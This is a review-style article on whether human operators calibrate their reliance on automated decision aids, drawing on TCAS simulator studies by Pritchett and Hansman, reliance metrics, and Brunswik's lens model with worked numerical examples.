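# Do operators calibrate their reliance on automated decision aids? The evidence from judgment analysis and related experiments

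## What it means to rely on a decision aid well

A decision aid is an automated system that gives a person a judgment, alarm or recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. Pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors use such aids, and since the 1980s psychologists and engineers have asked whether these operators rely on an aid as much as its accuracy warrants. Operators can make avoidable errors by following a poor aid or ignoring a good one.

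A pilot is descending toward one of two closely spaced parallel runways while a second aircraft approaches the other. The pilot's aircraft has the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and commands a climb or a descent when it computes a risk of collision. The alarm sounds, but on the traffic display the second aircraft still seems to be keeping to its own side, and the pilot sees no danger. The equipment on the two aircraft has already coordinated a climb for one and a descent for the other, and these manoeuvres are designed for both crews to comply.

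Pilots in this position often do not comply. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, report that in their earlier simulator experiments pilots departed from the commands of a modified TCAS in 40% of parallel approaches. Aircraft lost safe separation less often with the system than without it, but non-compliance reduced this benefit. The pilots seemed to react when the other aircraft strayed into the strip between the two approach paths, a simpler test than the alarm's that gave worse protection.

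Operators can be right to refuse an aid's command. In a 1993 questionnaire study of TCAS II, pilots reported deliberately not following 24.7% of commanded manoeuvres. Some explained that they could see the other aircraft or had learned its crew's intentions over the radio, information that was not available to the alarm. Obedience is just as hard to interpret because, as Pritchett and Hansman point out, a pilot who climbs on command may have trusted the alarm outright or may have checked the display first and agreed.

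### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's attitude toward the aid, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. Reliance is what the operator does with the aid's output, and researchers measure it from behaviour. An operator over-relies on the aid by giving it more influence than would make the final judgments most accurate, and under-relies by giving it less.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley drew a similar distinction. They used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor poorly or decide badly, and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. A pilot who ignores an alarm may therefore be responding sensibly to how it was designed. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for cases where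 designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who still have to run it.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See explain why trust and reliance can diverge. In a model they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and other factors then affect whether the operator relies on the aid. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. An operator who trusts the aid moderately may still work by hand if he trusts himself more. In one experiment they review, people were more confident in their own ability than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour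 and performed exactly as well as they did.

People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that recorded both trust ratings and behaviour, and found that the correlation between them across people was on average quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A designer who improves an alarm and then surveys the crews could therefore see a large rise in trust and wrongly conclude that the crews now use the alarm as much as they should.

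Lee and See describe well-placed trust by plotting trust against the automation's true capability. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where it matches capability. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. They also define resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If one aid is right 60% of the time and another 95%, and an operator trusts them almost equally, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust the collision alarm but doubt the ground-proximity warning in the same cockpit. With high temporal specificity, the pilot would also trust the alarm less during manoeuvres that it handles badly.

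Temporal specificity is hard to achieve because trust takes time to adjust. Lee and Neville Moray, in work that Lee and See summarise, modelled operators' trust over time with a first-order differential equation, in which a fault has most of its effect on trust immediately and the remaining effect fades exponentially. Their time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. Distrust can also sustain itself, because operators who switch off an automatic pump controller no longer see how it performs and have little chance to learn that it has improved. They can more easily relearn how reliable an alarm or a recommendation is, because they can watch it without obeying it.

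### Average accuracy and single cases

An operator whose trust matches an aid's average capability must still decide how to respond to a particular alarm. Relying on an aid well therefore involves two abilities. An operator can have either without the other, but discussions of "appropriate reliance" often conflate them. Calibrated reliance means relying on the aid more or less as its accuracy relative to the operator's own rises or falls. Case-by-case discrimination means accepting the aid's output more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

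Suppose an aid makes 100 judgments, each either "threat" or "no threat", and 80 of them are right. The operator accepts 70 of the 80 right judgments and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong judgment always gives the right answer.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Aid wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
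| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

This operator's final answer is right in 78 cases, made up of 70 correct acceptances and 8 correct rejections. Accepting every output would have given 80. The operator does worse than that even though the acceptance rate, 82%, almost equals the aid's accuracy, and even though the operator discriminates between right and wrong outputs, accepting 87.5% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

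The trouble is in the 18 rejections. Eight of them repaired an error and ten created one. Rejecting helps only if more than half of the rejected outputs are wrong, and when most outputs are right that is a demanding condition. Write p for the aid's accuracy, w for the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and r for the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. The final accuracy is then

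p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w,

and this exceeds p only when w/r is greater than p/(1 − p). For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the operator must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one. Here the rates are 40% and 12.5%, a ratio of 3.2, which falls short.

The required ratio rises with the aid's accuracy, to 9 for an aid that is right 90% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. An operator with the same two rejection rates would raise accuracy from 70% to just over 73% with a 70% aid, but lower it from 90% to about 83% with a 90% aid. Replacing an aid with a better one can therefore make the operator's checking harmful where it was once useful, even if the operator spots errors as well as before. That ability may also change, since a better aid's remaining errors could be easier or harder to spot.

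Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the general relation between acceptance and accuracy for two-choice decisions. By their formulas, someone who accepts 82 of 100 outputs from an aid that is 80% accurate can get from 62 to 98 decisions correct, depending on which outputs they accept. Accepting 82 at random would give about 69 correct on average, so the operator's 78 reflects some skill. Anyone who accepts fewer than 60% of this aid's outputs is certain to do worse than the aid alone.

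When people accept an aid's outputs as often as the aid is right, their acceptance rate is especially uninformative about how accurate their final decisions are, because the range of possible accuracy is widest at that point. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right two times in three. People who accept exactly two-thirds of its outputs can get anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of their decisions right.

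Matching the acceptance rate to the aid's accuracy is also a poor target for operators who cannot tell good outputs from bad. An operator who accepts a random 80% of the outputs of an aid that is 80% accurate will be right 68% of the time on average, twelve points less than by accepting them all. Accepting only some outputs makes sense only if the operator can tell which are more likely to be right. Otherwise, the operator does best by accepting every output if the aid is the better judge, or by ignoring the aid if the operator is the better judge.

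### Why a reliance rate needs a benchmark

The 82% acceptance rate doesn't show whether the operator in the example is over-relying or under-relying on the aid, because that depends on what information the operator has. If the display holds enough information to expose every one of the aid's errors, the best possible operator would accept exactly 80 outputs and score 100. By that standard, 82 acceptances is slight over-reliance. But the operator may have only a vague unease about some outputs, which prompted the 18 rejections. The aid was right in 10 of those 18 cases, so the operator would do best to ignore the unease and accept all 100 outputs, which makes 82 acceptances under-reliance.

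Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, built a general method on this kind of comparison. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the aid when its answer differs from the person's own, because agreement doesn't show whether the aid influenced the person. Counting only disagreements can greatly change the measured reliance. Suppose the operator above would have given the aid's answer unprompted in 70 of the 82 accepted cases. Then only 30 disagreements remain, the operator followed the aid in 12 of them, and the reliance level is 40%.

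They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between the two answers as well as that information permits. Always following the better of the two judges gives a lower reference point. A person's shortfall from the ideal has two parts. Reliance loss is what an ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to follow the aid as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the aid in the wrong cases. In the 100-case example, if the aid's errors are all detectable, the best score at 82 acceptances is 98. The operator's shortfall of 22 therefore consists of 2 points of reliance loss and 20 of discrimination loss.

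Real data can look much the same. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, which fits Bansal and colleagues' suspicion of over-reliance. But correcting only how often they followed it would have recovered very little of the lost performance, because nearly all the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. This calculation sets a high ideal by treating the outcome of each question as knowable in advance, though a more cautious version supported the same conclusions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting their opinions, so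 nearly all the possible improvement would have come from following the AI more often.

Experimenters often use looser definitions, counting any acceptance of a wrong output as over-reliance and any rejection of a right one as under-reliance. These definitions are convenient but misleading. By that count, the operator in the example over-relied 12 times and under-relied 10 times, which suggests too much reliance on the aid, even though accepting every output would have raised the score. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for classifying the same outcomes. They also warn that two common measures, how often people agree with the aid and how often they switch to its answer, do not show whether the agreement or switch was warranted.

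Counting correct answers treats all errors alike. But a pilot may do well to obey a collision alarm that is usually false, because an unnecessary climb wastes some fuel, while failing to avoid a collision kills people. When some errors do more harm than others, the benchmark has to weight them accordingly.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method measures all of this. Judgment analysts use the lens model, which statistically relates the true state of the world, the cues to it and a person's judgment. It suits judgments on a continuous scale, where "right" and "wrong" are too crude, and it can show whether an operator's judgments track the truth, the aid or both. Detection experiments with alarms let researchers set the odds and the penalties for errors, calculate the best possible use of the aid and measure how far people fall short of it. Advice experiments usually record a person's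 own answer before showing the aid's, which shows directly how well people tell good advice from bad in each case. Their weakness is that the participants are usually novices, as they were in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

In flight simulations, researchers introduce failures and observe how trained crews respond. This can reveal automation bias, the habit of using an aid's output instead of looking for other information, although each crew faces only a few failures. Researchers must also decide whether to judge pilots by accuracy (correspondence) or by consistency with all the available information (coherence). Operational records show what operators do when the danger is real, but they seldom show what operators would have decided without the aid, which researchers need to know to work out how much reliance would have been right.

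## The lens model and how it measures reliance on an aid

A pilot in level flight watches another aircraft on a traffic display and tries to judge how close it will pass. The aircraft won't pass for some minutes, so the pilot has to infer the miss distance from the other aircraft's present range, heading and speed. Each reading helps predict the miss distance, but only imperfectly, because the sensors have errors and the other crew may turn.

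In the lens model, these readings are the cues and the miss distance is the criterion. The psychologist Egon Brunswik drew the criterion on the left, the judgment on the right and the cues in a column between them. Lines spread from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgment, as light does through a lens. The lines on the left represent how closely each cue follows the criterion, and the lines on the right represent how much the person relies on each cue. An arc joining the criterion and the judgment represents achievement, which is the correlation between the two over many cases.

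Brunswik described both halves in the same terms because a person's accuracy depends on both. A pilot who judges miss distances badly may be using good cues badly, or may have cues that nobody could judge accurately from. Brunswik thought undependable cues were the more basic source of error. An error therefore doesn't prove that the person or aid that made it is poor at the task.

In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues trace the image of the lens to Fritz Heider, a colleague of Brunswik's in the late 1920s and early 1930s, who sketched it in private notebooks. Heider had little interest in experiments or measurement, but Brunswik made them central and used the model to study perception, such as how people judge an object's size or distance.

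### Judgment analysis

Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgment. In his 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median clinician's achievement was 0.47, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

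Hammond also used regression to find how each clinician had combined the four cues, and how the same cues related to the IQ scores. These two regressions are the core of judgment analysis. The analyst collects many cases in which the cues and the criterion are known, asks a person to judge them all, and then uses the cues to predict both the person's judgments and the criterion. Comparing the weights shows where the person relies too heavily on a weak cue or neglects a strong one.

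In 1964 Hammond's group and the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker condensed the comparison into the lens model equation:

achievement = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Name | How the analyst calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| R_e | Task predictability | Correlation between the criterion and the regression's predictions of it from the cues |
| R_s | Consistency | Correlation between the person's judgments and the regression's predictions of them from the cues |
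| G | Linear knowledge | Correlation between the two sets of predictions |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge | Correlation between the parts of the criterion and the judgments that the regressions leave unexplained |

The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the person made the judgments. Regression splits each judgment into a part that the cues predict and a leftover, and splits the criterion in the same way. The leftovers from a least-squares regression never correlate with the cues, so they cannot correlate with anything the regressions predict from those cues. The judgments can therefore correlate with the criterion only if the two predicted parts correlate with each other or the two leftovers do. The equation adds these two contributions, weighted by the R terms.

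Suppose the pilot's task has a predictability of 0.9, and the pilot has a consistency of 0.8 and linear knowledge of 0.95. If C is zero, achievement is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.68. Perfect linear knowledge would raise achievement only to 0.72, while perfect consistency would raise it to 0.86. This pilot knows how to weigh the cues and loses accuracy mostly by weighing them differently from case to case, so further teaching about the cues would help little.

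If C is 0.2, achievement rises from 0.68 to 0.74, because the pilot's departures from the fitted rule tend to go in the right direction. The pilot may have heard the other crew's plans over the radio, as some pilots who disobeyed TCAS commands had, while the analyst recorded only what was on the display. C can also be positive when the cues are related to the criterion in a curved or conditional way and the pilot understands this.

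### Typical values

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model statistics from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The means were 0.55 for achievement, 0.79 for task predictability, 0.80 for consistency, 0.81 for linear knowledge and 0.05 for unmodelled knowledge. The published version (2008) covers 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions.

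Results vary widely among the studies behind these averages. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, list a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had a correlation of practically zero with how long the patients survived. In another study on the list, psychology students forecast sales with an achievement of 0.98. An unreliable criterion lowers any judge's measured achievement, and Kaufmann and colleagues argue that earlier meta-analyses understated the components of achievement because they didn't correct for measurement error.

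In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, people were about as skilled in noisy environments as in predictable ones. Neither linear knowledge nor consistency correlated with task predictability, though in field studies people were more consistent when the task was more predictable. The number of cues mattered more, with mean linear knowledge at 0.88 for two or three cues and 0.71 for more than three. All the field studies had more than three cues.

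Experts did not achieve more than novices overall. Their linear knowledge was lower (0.68 against 0.83), but their unmodelled knowledge, C, was higher (0.17 against 0.03). After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but matched the environment no better. The higher C suggests that experts draw on information missing from the analyst's list of cues, and a decision aid that works from a similar list will miss that information too.

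Inconsistency lowers people's accuracy enough that a linear model of a person is usually more accurate than the person. The model applies the person's average weights to every case, which sets R_s to 1. Its expected accuracy is G·R_e, which averaged 0.64 across the environments, against 0.55 for the people. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test would apply each model to new cases. Even so, an aid could be more accurate than its operator without using any knowledge the operator lacks.

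Practice helped, and people learned faster when they were told how the cues actually relate to the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people learned faster when they were given the right answer after each case or a description of how they themselves weighted the cues. An operator who finds out only whether the aid was right may therefore be slow to learn how much weight the aid deserves.

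### Adding the aid as a second judge

An automated aid also turns cues into a judgment, so an analyst can model it the same way as a human judge. The n-system lens model relates any number of judges to one set of cues and one criterion. Each judge has its own weights, consistency and achievement. To compare two judges, the analyst replaces the criterion with the second judge's judgments, and the lens model equation then breaks down the agreement between the two instead of the accuracy of one.

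An aid that applies a fixed linear formula has a consistency of 1 and leaves nothing unexplained. An operator with a consistency of 0.8, whose weights match the formula with a G of 0.95, will agree with it at 0.76 (0.8 × 0.95). A perfectly consistent operator with a G of 0.76 will show the same agreement. The first operator weighs the cues much as the aid does but applies those weights unevenly, while the second weighs the cues differently. A designer who saw only the 0.76 could not tell whether to help the operator apply the policy consistently or to explain why the aid weighs the cues as it does. Researchers have used this analysis to compare people's judgments of collision risk with an alarm's and to follow how people learn from an automated judge.

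In the n-system model, the judges work in parallel, but an operator usually sees the aid's output before deciding. Seong and colleagues built a hybrid model for this situation, in which the aid's output is one more cue in the operator's lens. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) presents the framework and suggests giving operators lens model statistics about the aid's policy and performance. Participants received such statistics in the aircraft-identification task reported in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008).

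The hybrid model measures reliance by degree. An analyst regresses the operator's final judgments on the ordinary cues and the aid's output, and the weight on the output measures how much it influences the operator's judgments. A second regression, of the criterion on the same predictors, gives the weight the operator should give the output. The operator over-relies on the aid if the operator's weight is greater than this and under-relies if it is smaller. For judgments on a continuous scale, the second regression therefore provides a benchmark for reliance, which a simple acceptance rate does not.

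### Calibrated reliance in numbers

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if a single number, the judgment the operator would have made alone, stands in for all the ordinary cues. Suppose the aid's output correlates 0.8 with the truth, the operator's own judgment correlates 0.6 with it, and the two correlate 0.5 with each other. With every measure in standard units, the best weight for the aid is

(0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.67,

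and the best weight for the operator's own judgment, by the same formula with the roles exchanged, is 0.27. The final judgments then correlate 0.83 with the truth, slightly better than the aid alone.

The aid now deteriorates, perhaps because a sensor drifts, and its correlation with the truth falls to 0.5. Its correlation with the operator's judgment stays at 0.5. If the operator keeps the old weights, the final judgments correlate 0.59 with the truth, a little worse than if the operator worked alone. The best weights are now 0.27 for the aid and 0.47 for the operator's own judgment, which give a correlation of 0.64.

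| How the operator forms the final judgment | Accuracy with the good aid | Accuracy with the deteriorated aid |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Aid's output only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Weights of 0.67 (aid) and 0.27 (own) | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Weights of 0.27 (aid) and 0.47 (own) | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Equal weights | 0.81 | 0.64 |

When the aid deteriorates, a calibrated operator switches from the weights in the third row to those in the fourth. An operator who keeps the third row's weights over-relies on the weaker aid, and one who used the fourth row's weights from the start would have under-relied on the aid while it was good. Each mistake lowers accuracy by about 0.05 or 0.06.

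The bottom row shows an operator who always gives the two judgments equal weight. This operator never responds to the aid's quality, and so is not calibrated at all, but still comes within 0.03 of the best possible accuracy with the good aid and within 0.01 with the deteriorated one. Accuracy changes slowly near the best weights, so a wide range of weights does almost as well. Good final accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an operator has adjusted to the aid. To test for adjustment, an analyst has to estimate the operator's weights before and after the aid changes.

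Simple averaging also works poorly when the aid is weak enough. If the aid's correlation with the truth fell to 0.2, the equally weighted average would correlate only 0.46 with the truth, and the operator would do far better alone. The best weight on the aid is already zero when the aid's correlation has fallen to 0.3, because the operator's own judgment then contains all the information the aid carries about the truth.

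The weight the aid deserves also depends on how closely its output correlates with the operator's judgment. If the operator's own accuracy stayed at 0.6 but the good aid's output correlated 0.75 with their judgment instead of 0.5, the best weight on their own judgment would be zero, and they should adopt the aid's answer. If the correlation were only 0.2, combining the two well would give an accuracy of 0.92. An operator therefore needs to know where the aid gets its information as well as how often it is right. Designers can gain more from an aid whose errors differ from the operator's than from a slightly more accurate one that fails on the same cases.

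### Copying or agreeing

In the worked example, the analyst knows what the operator would have judged alone. In practice, the analyst often has only the cues, the aid's output and the final judgment. If the aid and the operator also use the same cues, as they often do, the analyst may be unable to tell from a regression whether the operator copied the aid or reached the same answer independently.

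In the extreme case, the aid's output is an exact weighted sum of cues that operators can also see. An operator who copies the aid every time and one who ignores it but happens to weigh the cues in the same way will then make identical judgments, so no statistical analysis of those judgments can show which of them is relying on the aid.

When the aid's output partly overlaps with the other cues, the analyst can in principle still estimate the operator's reliance on it, but less precisely. If the other cues predict the aid's output with a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the weight on that output is about 3.2 times as large as it would be without the overlap. The analyst would need roughly ten times as many cases to estimate the weight with the same precision.

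The simple correlation between the aid's outputs and the final judgments can't replace the lens model's measure of reliance. In the worked example, the operator who weighs the good aid correctly produces final judgments that correlate 0.96 with its outputs, which could easily be mistaken for blind copying. An operator who never looked at the aid would still show a correlation of 0.5.

Experimenters can distinguish reliance on the aid from independent agreement with it by recording the operator's own judgment before revealing the aid's, although an operator who has already committed to an answer may treat the aid differently. They can also give the aid errors that are unrelated to the visible cues. If those errors appear in the operator's judgments, they can only have come from the aid.

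### What a linear model leaves out

The regression gives each cue a single weight across all the cases. But people may use different cues on different occasions, and Brunswik thought this ability to substitute one cue for another was central to how people cope with an uncertain world. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the standard method does not capture it. This omission is serious for the study of reliance, because an operator who follows the aid in fog and ignores it in clear weather may be discriminating well, yet the regression will give the aid one middling weight. The lens model is therefore better suited to measuring calibrated reliance than case-by-case discrimination, unless the analyst includes the conditions under which the weight should change.

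A linear rule may also misdescribe how the person thinks. In the Brunswik Society's 2016 newsletter, Mandeep Dhami discusses the objection that regression models of court judges are psychologically implausible, and recommends simpler rules that use only a few cues. The pilots in Pritchett and Hansman's simulator seemed to follow such a rule. A regression can approximate it, but part of the mismatch will appear as inconsistency in the person's judgments.

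Pilots must also turn a judgment of risk into a decision to climb or not. In the same newsletter, Jason Beckstead describes a "bifocal" lens model that analyses both the judgment and the decision from the same person. Among clinicians, the accuracy of risk judgments had little or no relation to how closely treatment decisions followed them. Similarly, a pilot could take proper account of an alarm when estimating the danger and still fail to act on the estimate.

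Achievement is a correlation, so constant errors don't affect it. An aid that overstated every miss distance by two miles would score as well as one that was exactly right, but pilots who believed it would be in danger. To account for these errors, Thomas Stewart combined the lens model in 1990 with a skill score from weather forecasting that penalises them.

Each of these statistics requires many cases per person. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled, each person made 88 judgments on average. Even with 88 cases, an estimated correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.72, and with 45 cases the interval widens to about 0.37 to 0.76. With this much sampling error, a shift from the best weights for the good aid to the best weights for the deteriorated one could easily go undetected. Experimenters can present hundreds of artificial cases, but this makes it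 harder to achieve the representative design that Brunswik demanded, in which cases are sampled as they occur in the person's real environment.

### A neural-network alternative

Yoon, He and Bolton (2016), in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*, replaced both regressions with a type of neural network that can fit non-linear rules and measures how much each group of inputs contributed. They took their data from the training phase of an earlier air traffic experiment, when participants had no help from automation. Six engineering students each saw 45 encounters on a cockpit display. In each one, they watched another aircraft for 15 to 30 seconds, then judged the probability that it would come within five nautical miles of their own.

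The network fitted the judgments of all six students better than regression did, but it fitted the true probabilities worse. Yoon and colleagues conclude that networks may suit people whose judgments a linear rule describes poorly, while regression may suit the criterion in a task like this one. If so, some of what a linear analysis counts as inconsistency is a consistent but non-linear policy.

The comparison was uneven, though. The regression used two cues that the original researchers had already calculated from the flight paths, the expected miss distance and a measure of its uncertainty, and these bore almost directly on the true probability. The network used only raw speeds, headings and distances. Yoon and colleagues also measured fit on the same 45 encounters they had used to build the models, and a flexible model can fit a small sample well by matching chance variation in it. A test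 on new encounters would show whether the network had captured the students' policies.

The network also lacks much of what makes the lens model useful. Its residuals can correlate with its predictions, so the lens model equation no longer holds and achievement no longer divides neatly into knowledge, consistency and predictability. Its weights are also harder to interpret. The regression showed that the two students with the lowest achievement had treated a larger expected miss distance as a sign of greater danger, whereas the network's weights had no clear relation to achievement. The network may be a reasonable choice for predicting an operator's next judgment, but regression will usually reveal more about whether the operator gives an aid too much weight.

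### Judging the aid itself

An operator can adjust the weight they give an aid only after judging how good it is, and they must judge that from imperfect cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) applies the lens model to this step in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model. The criterion is the system's actual trustworthiness, and the judgment is the trustworthiness a person perceives. The cues include published accuracy figures, explanations of single outputs, the maker's logo and a colleague's opinion.

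In the model, an accurate assessment requires cues that are relevant, available to the person, detected and properly used. A famous brand is available to everyone but may reveal little about accuracy. The quality of the data used to build the system is highly relevant, but users may have no access to it. If a designer puts it behind an inconspicuous link, it is available, but users may not detect it. People can also misuse a cue they have noticed. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences with a system sway lay people more than the results of large-scale tests.

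In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on who uses it. A system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who does worse alone, but not for an expert who does better. Calibrated reliance therefore also depends on the operator. Schlicker and colleagues also include standards such as fairness and privacy, which may give a person good reason to reject an accurate aid.

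The model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues do not test it. No one can directly measure a system's overall trustworthiness, so an analyst cannot calculate achievement as Hammond could by checking his clinicians' estimates against IQ scores. An experimenter can avoid this problem by narrowing the question to accuracy on one task and setting that accuracy in advance.

Even an operator who learned the truth in ten cases and remembered them perfectly would have little evidence about whether the aid had deteriorated. If the aid's outputs correlated 0.5 with the truth in those cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86, which includes the 0.8 that the aid achieved before it deteriorated.

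## Lens-model studies of people working beside an automated judge

People and alarms often judge the same danger by different rules. Amy Pritchett, an aeronautical engineer, took part in two research programmes on the effects of this difference. In the earlier programme, she and John Hansman compared how people and alarms judged whether aircraft on parallel approaches would collide. In the later one, she and Ellen Bass had people predict conflicts between aircraft, first alone and then with an automated judge, to see what they learned from the judge and how well they understood it.

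Parallel approaches leave little time to settle a disagreement. In clear weather, the two crews keep apart by watching each other's aircraft. In cloud, air traffic controllers take over, and in the mid-1990s they could run independent approaches only to runways at least 4,300 feet apart, or 3,000 feet with a specialised radar. A good cockpit alarm might have allowed closer spacing, but with runways 2,000 feet apart, an aircraft that flies through its own approach path at 45 degrees reaches its neighbour's path in 9 to 12 seconds.

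### Airline pilots and TCAS commands

The 40% non-compliance rate comes from a simulator experiment by Pritchett and Hansman. They tested 18 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 15,200 hours. Each pilot flew 36 approaches to runways 4,300 feet apart, and on every approach the neighbouring aircraft strayed toward the pilot's own. In two-thirds of the approaches, a modified TCAS sounded an alarm and commanded a climb or descent. In the rest, pilots had only a traffic display and chose their own manoeuvre. The researchers counted pilots as complying if they responded within five seconds and climbed or descended at least as sharply as TCAS's designers had assumed.

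The approaches without commands provide a baseline for measuring reliance. On these, pilots flew the manoeuvre that TCAS would have commanded in 46 of 187 cases (25%). When they could see the command, they flew it in 227 of 382 cases (59%). If pilots would have flown it unprompted in a quarter of these cases, the command must have changed what they did in at least 46% of the rest. That figure estimates reliance as Guo and colleagues define it, which counts only cases where the person and the aid disagree.

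Slow reactions explain little of the non-compliance. Pilots began to manoeuvre within the five seconds in 66% of approaches, and only 61% of those manoeuvres matched the command. Turning seems to have mattered more. TCAS commands only climbs and descents, but pilots turned in about two-thirds of the approaches, and they turned more often when they disregarded the command. Pritchett and Hansman suggest that a pilot who was already turning away may have felt the climb or descent was no longer necessary.

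Near-misses, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, were less common when pilots saw and followed a command than when they saw none and flew a different manoeuvre. Even pilots who disregarded the command came within 1,000 feet less often than pilots without the system, perhaps because they still knew from the alarm when to act. These results suggest that the pilots relied too little on the commanded manoeuvres. The comparison is confounded, though, because pilots chose when to comply and may have done so more often in the easier encounters.

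Although the pilots often disregarded TCAS, they preferred flying with its commands to flying without them by a factor of four. When they ranked eight possible roles for the automation, they favoured an alarm with a suggested or mandatory manoeuvre over both fully manual and fully automatic avoidance.

Pritchett and Hansman also tested new traffic displays. One marked the path that the other aircraft was supposed to follow and magnified the area around the pilot's own aircraft, and another put the traffic on the main flight instrument. Pilots rated the two together eleven times as highly as the standard display for clarity of the picture. Yet with the new displays they complied less often and had more near-misses.

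An ideal pilot could never do worse with extra information, because he could ignore it, but these pilots seem to have used it to second-guess the alarm. Seventeen of the 18 liked having the other aircraft's path marked, and some said it freed them from monitoring how fast that aircraft was closing. TCAS calculates its alarms from the closing speed, so pilots who watched only the marked path would sometimes see no reason for a valid alarm.

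### How people detect a collision without an alarm

In *Experimental Study of Collision Detection Schema Used by Pilots*, Pritchett and Hansman (1996) removed the alarm to find out what rule people follow without it. They tested 19 people: two airline pilots, four flight instructors, two private pilots and eleven students. The runways were now 2,000 feet apart. Participants used a side-stick to keep their wings level in turbulence and pressed a button when they thought the neighbouring aircraft was blundering toward them. They then chose one of six avoidance manoeuvres, and a computer calculated how close the two aircraft would have come.

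Most participants completed 40 runs, which covered five displays, two levels of turbulence and four kinds of encounter, including one in which the other aircraft stayed on course. The simplest display showed the other aircraft's position and altitude. The second added the path it was supposed to follow, and the third added its heading. The last two also projected its position 15 seconds ahead, one from noisy measurements and the other from exact ones.

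TCAS sounds its alarm when the projected time to a collision falls below a set value, so a fast intruder triggers it at a greater distance than a slow one. People instead pressed the button when the other aircraft came within a certain sideways distance, which averaged 1,346 feet (standard deviation 345 feet) and hardly varied with the intruder's course. The time left before the closest approach therefore varied widely around an average of about 14 seconds. Some people reacted with 34 seconds to spare and others only after the aircraft had passed. The one exception was an intruder that flew straight through the participant's path at 45 degrees. People reacted to this one fastest, but it came so quickly that it was closer than usual when they did.

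A distance rule works well against a slow intruder. When the other aircraft approached at 15 degrees, participants' chosen manoeuvres would have led to near-misses in 4% of runs, compared with 47% if they had continued the approach. At 45 degrees, their manoeuvres would have led to near-misses in 42% of runs, compared with 39% if they had continued, so reacting was no better than doing nothing. In the straight-through encounters at 45 degrees, 91% of reactions came too late for any of the six manoeuvres to work.

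Participants let the other aircraft come closer before reacting when they had the simplest display, but they apparently used the same rule with every display. Pritchett and Hansman at first attributed the improvement with the other displays to the heading and trend information. In their later report, they found no reliable difference among the four richer displays, all of which marked the other aircraft's intended path, and concluded that the marking might explain the effect. Participants could compare the aircraft's symbol with a fixed line at a glance. They made little visible use of the aircraft's heading or projected position, even though these would have helped them allow for closing speed.

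Participants using the noisy projection reacted soonest on average, but they also raised false alarms in 8.3% of the encounters in which the other aircraft stayed on course. There were no false alarms with the exact projection. The difference amounts to about three encounters, so it is only weak evidence that people react to noise in a display as if the aircraft were moving.

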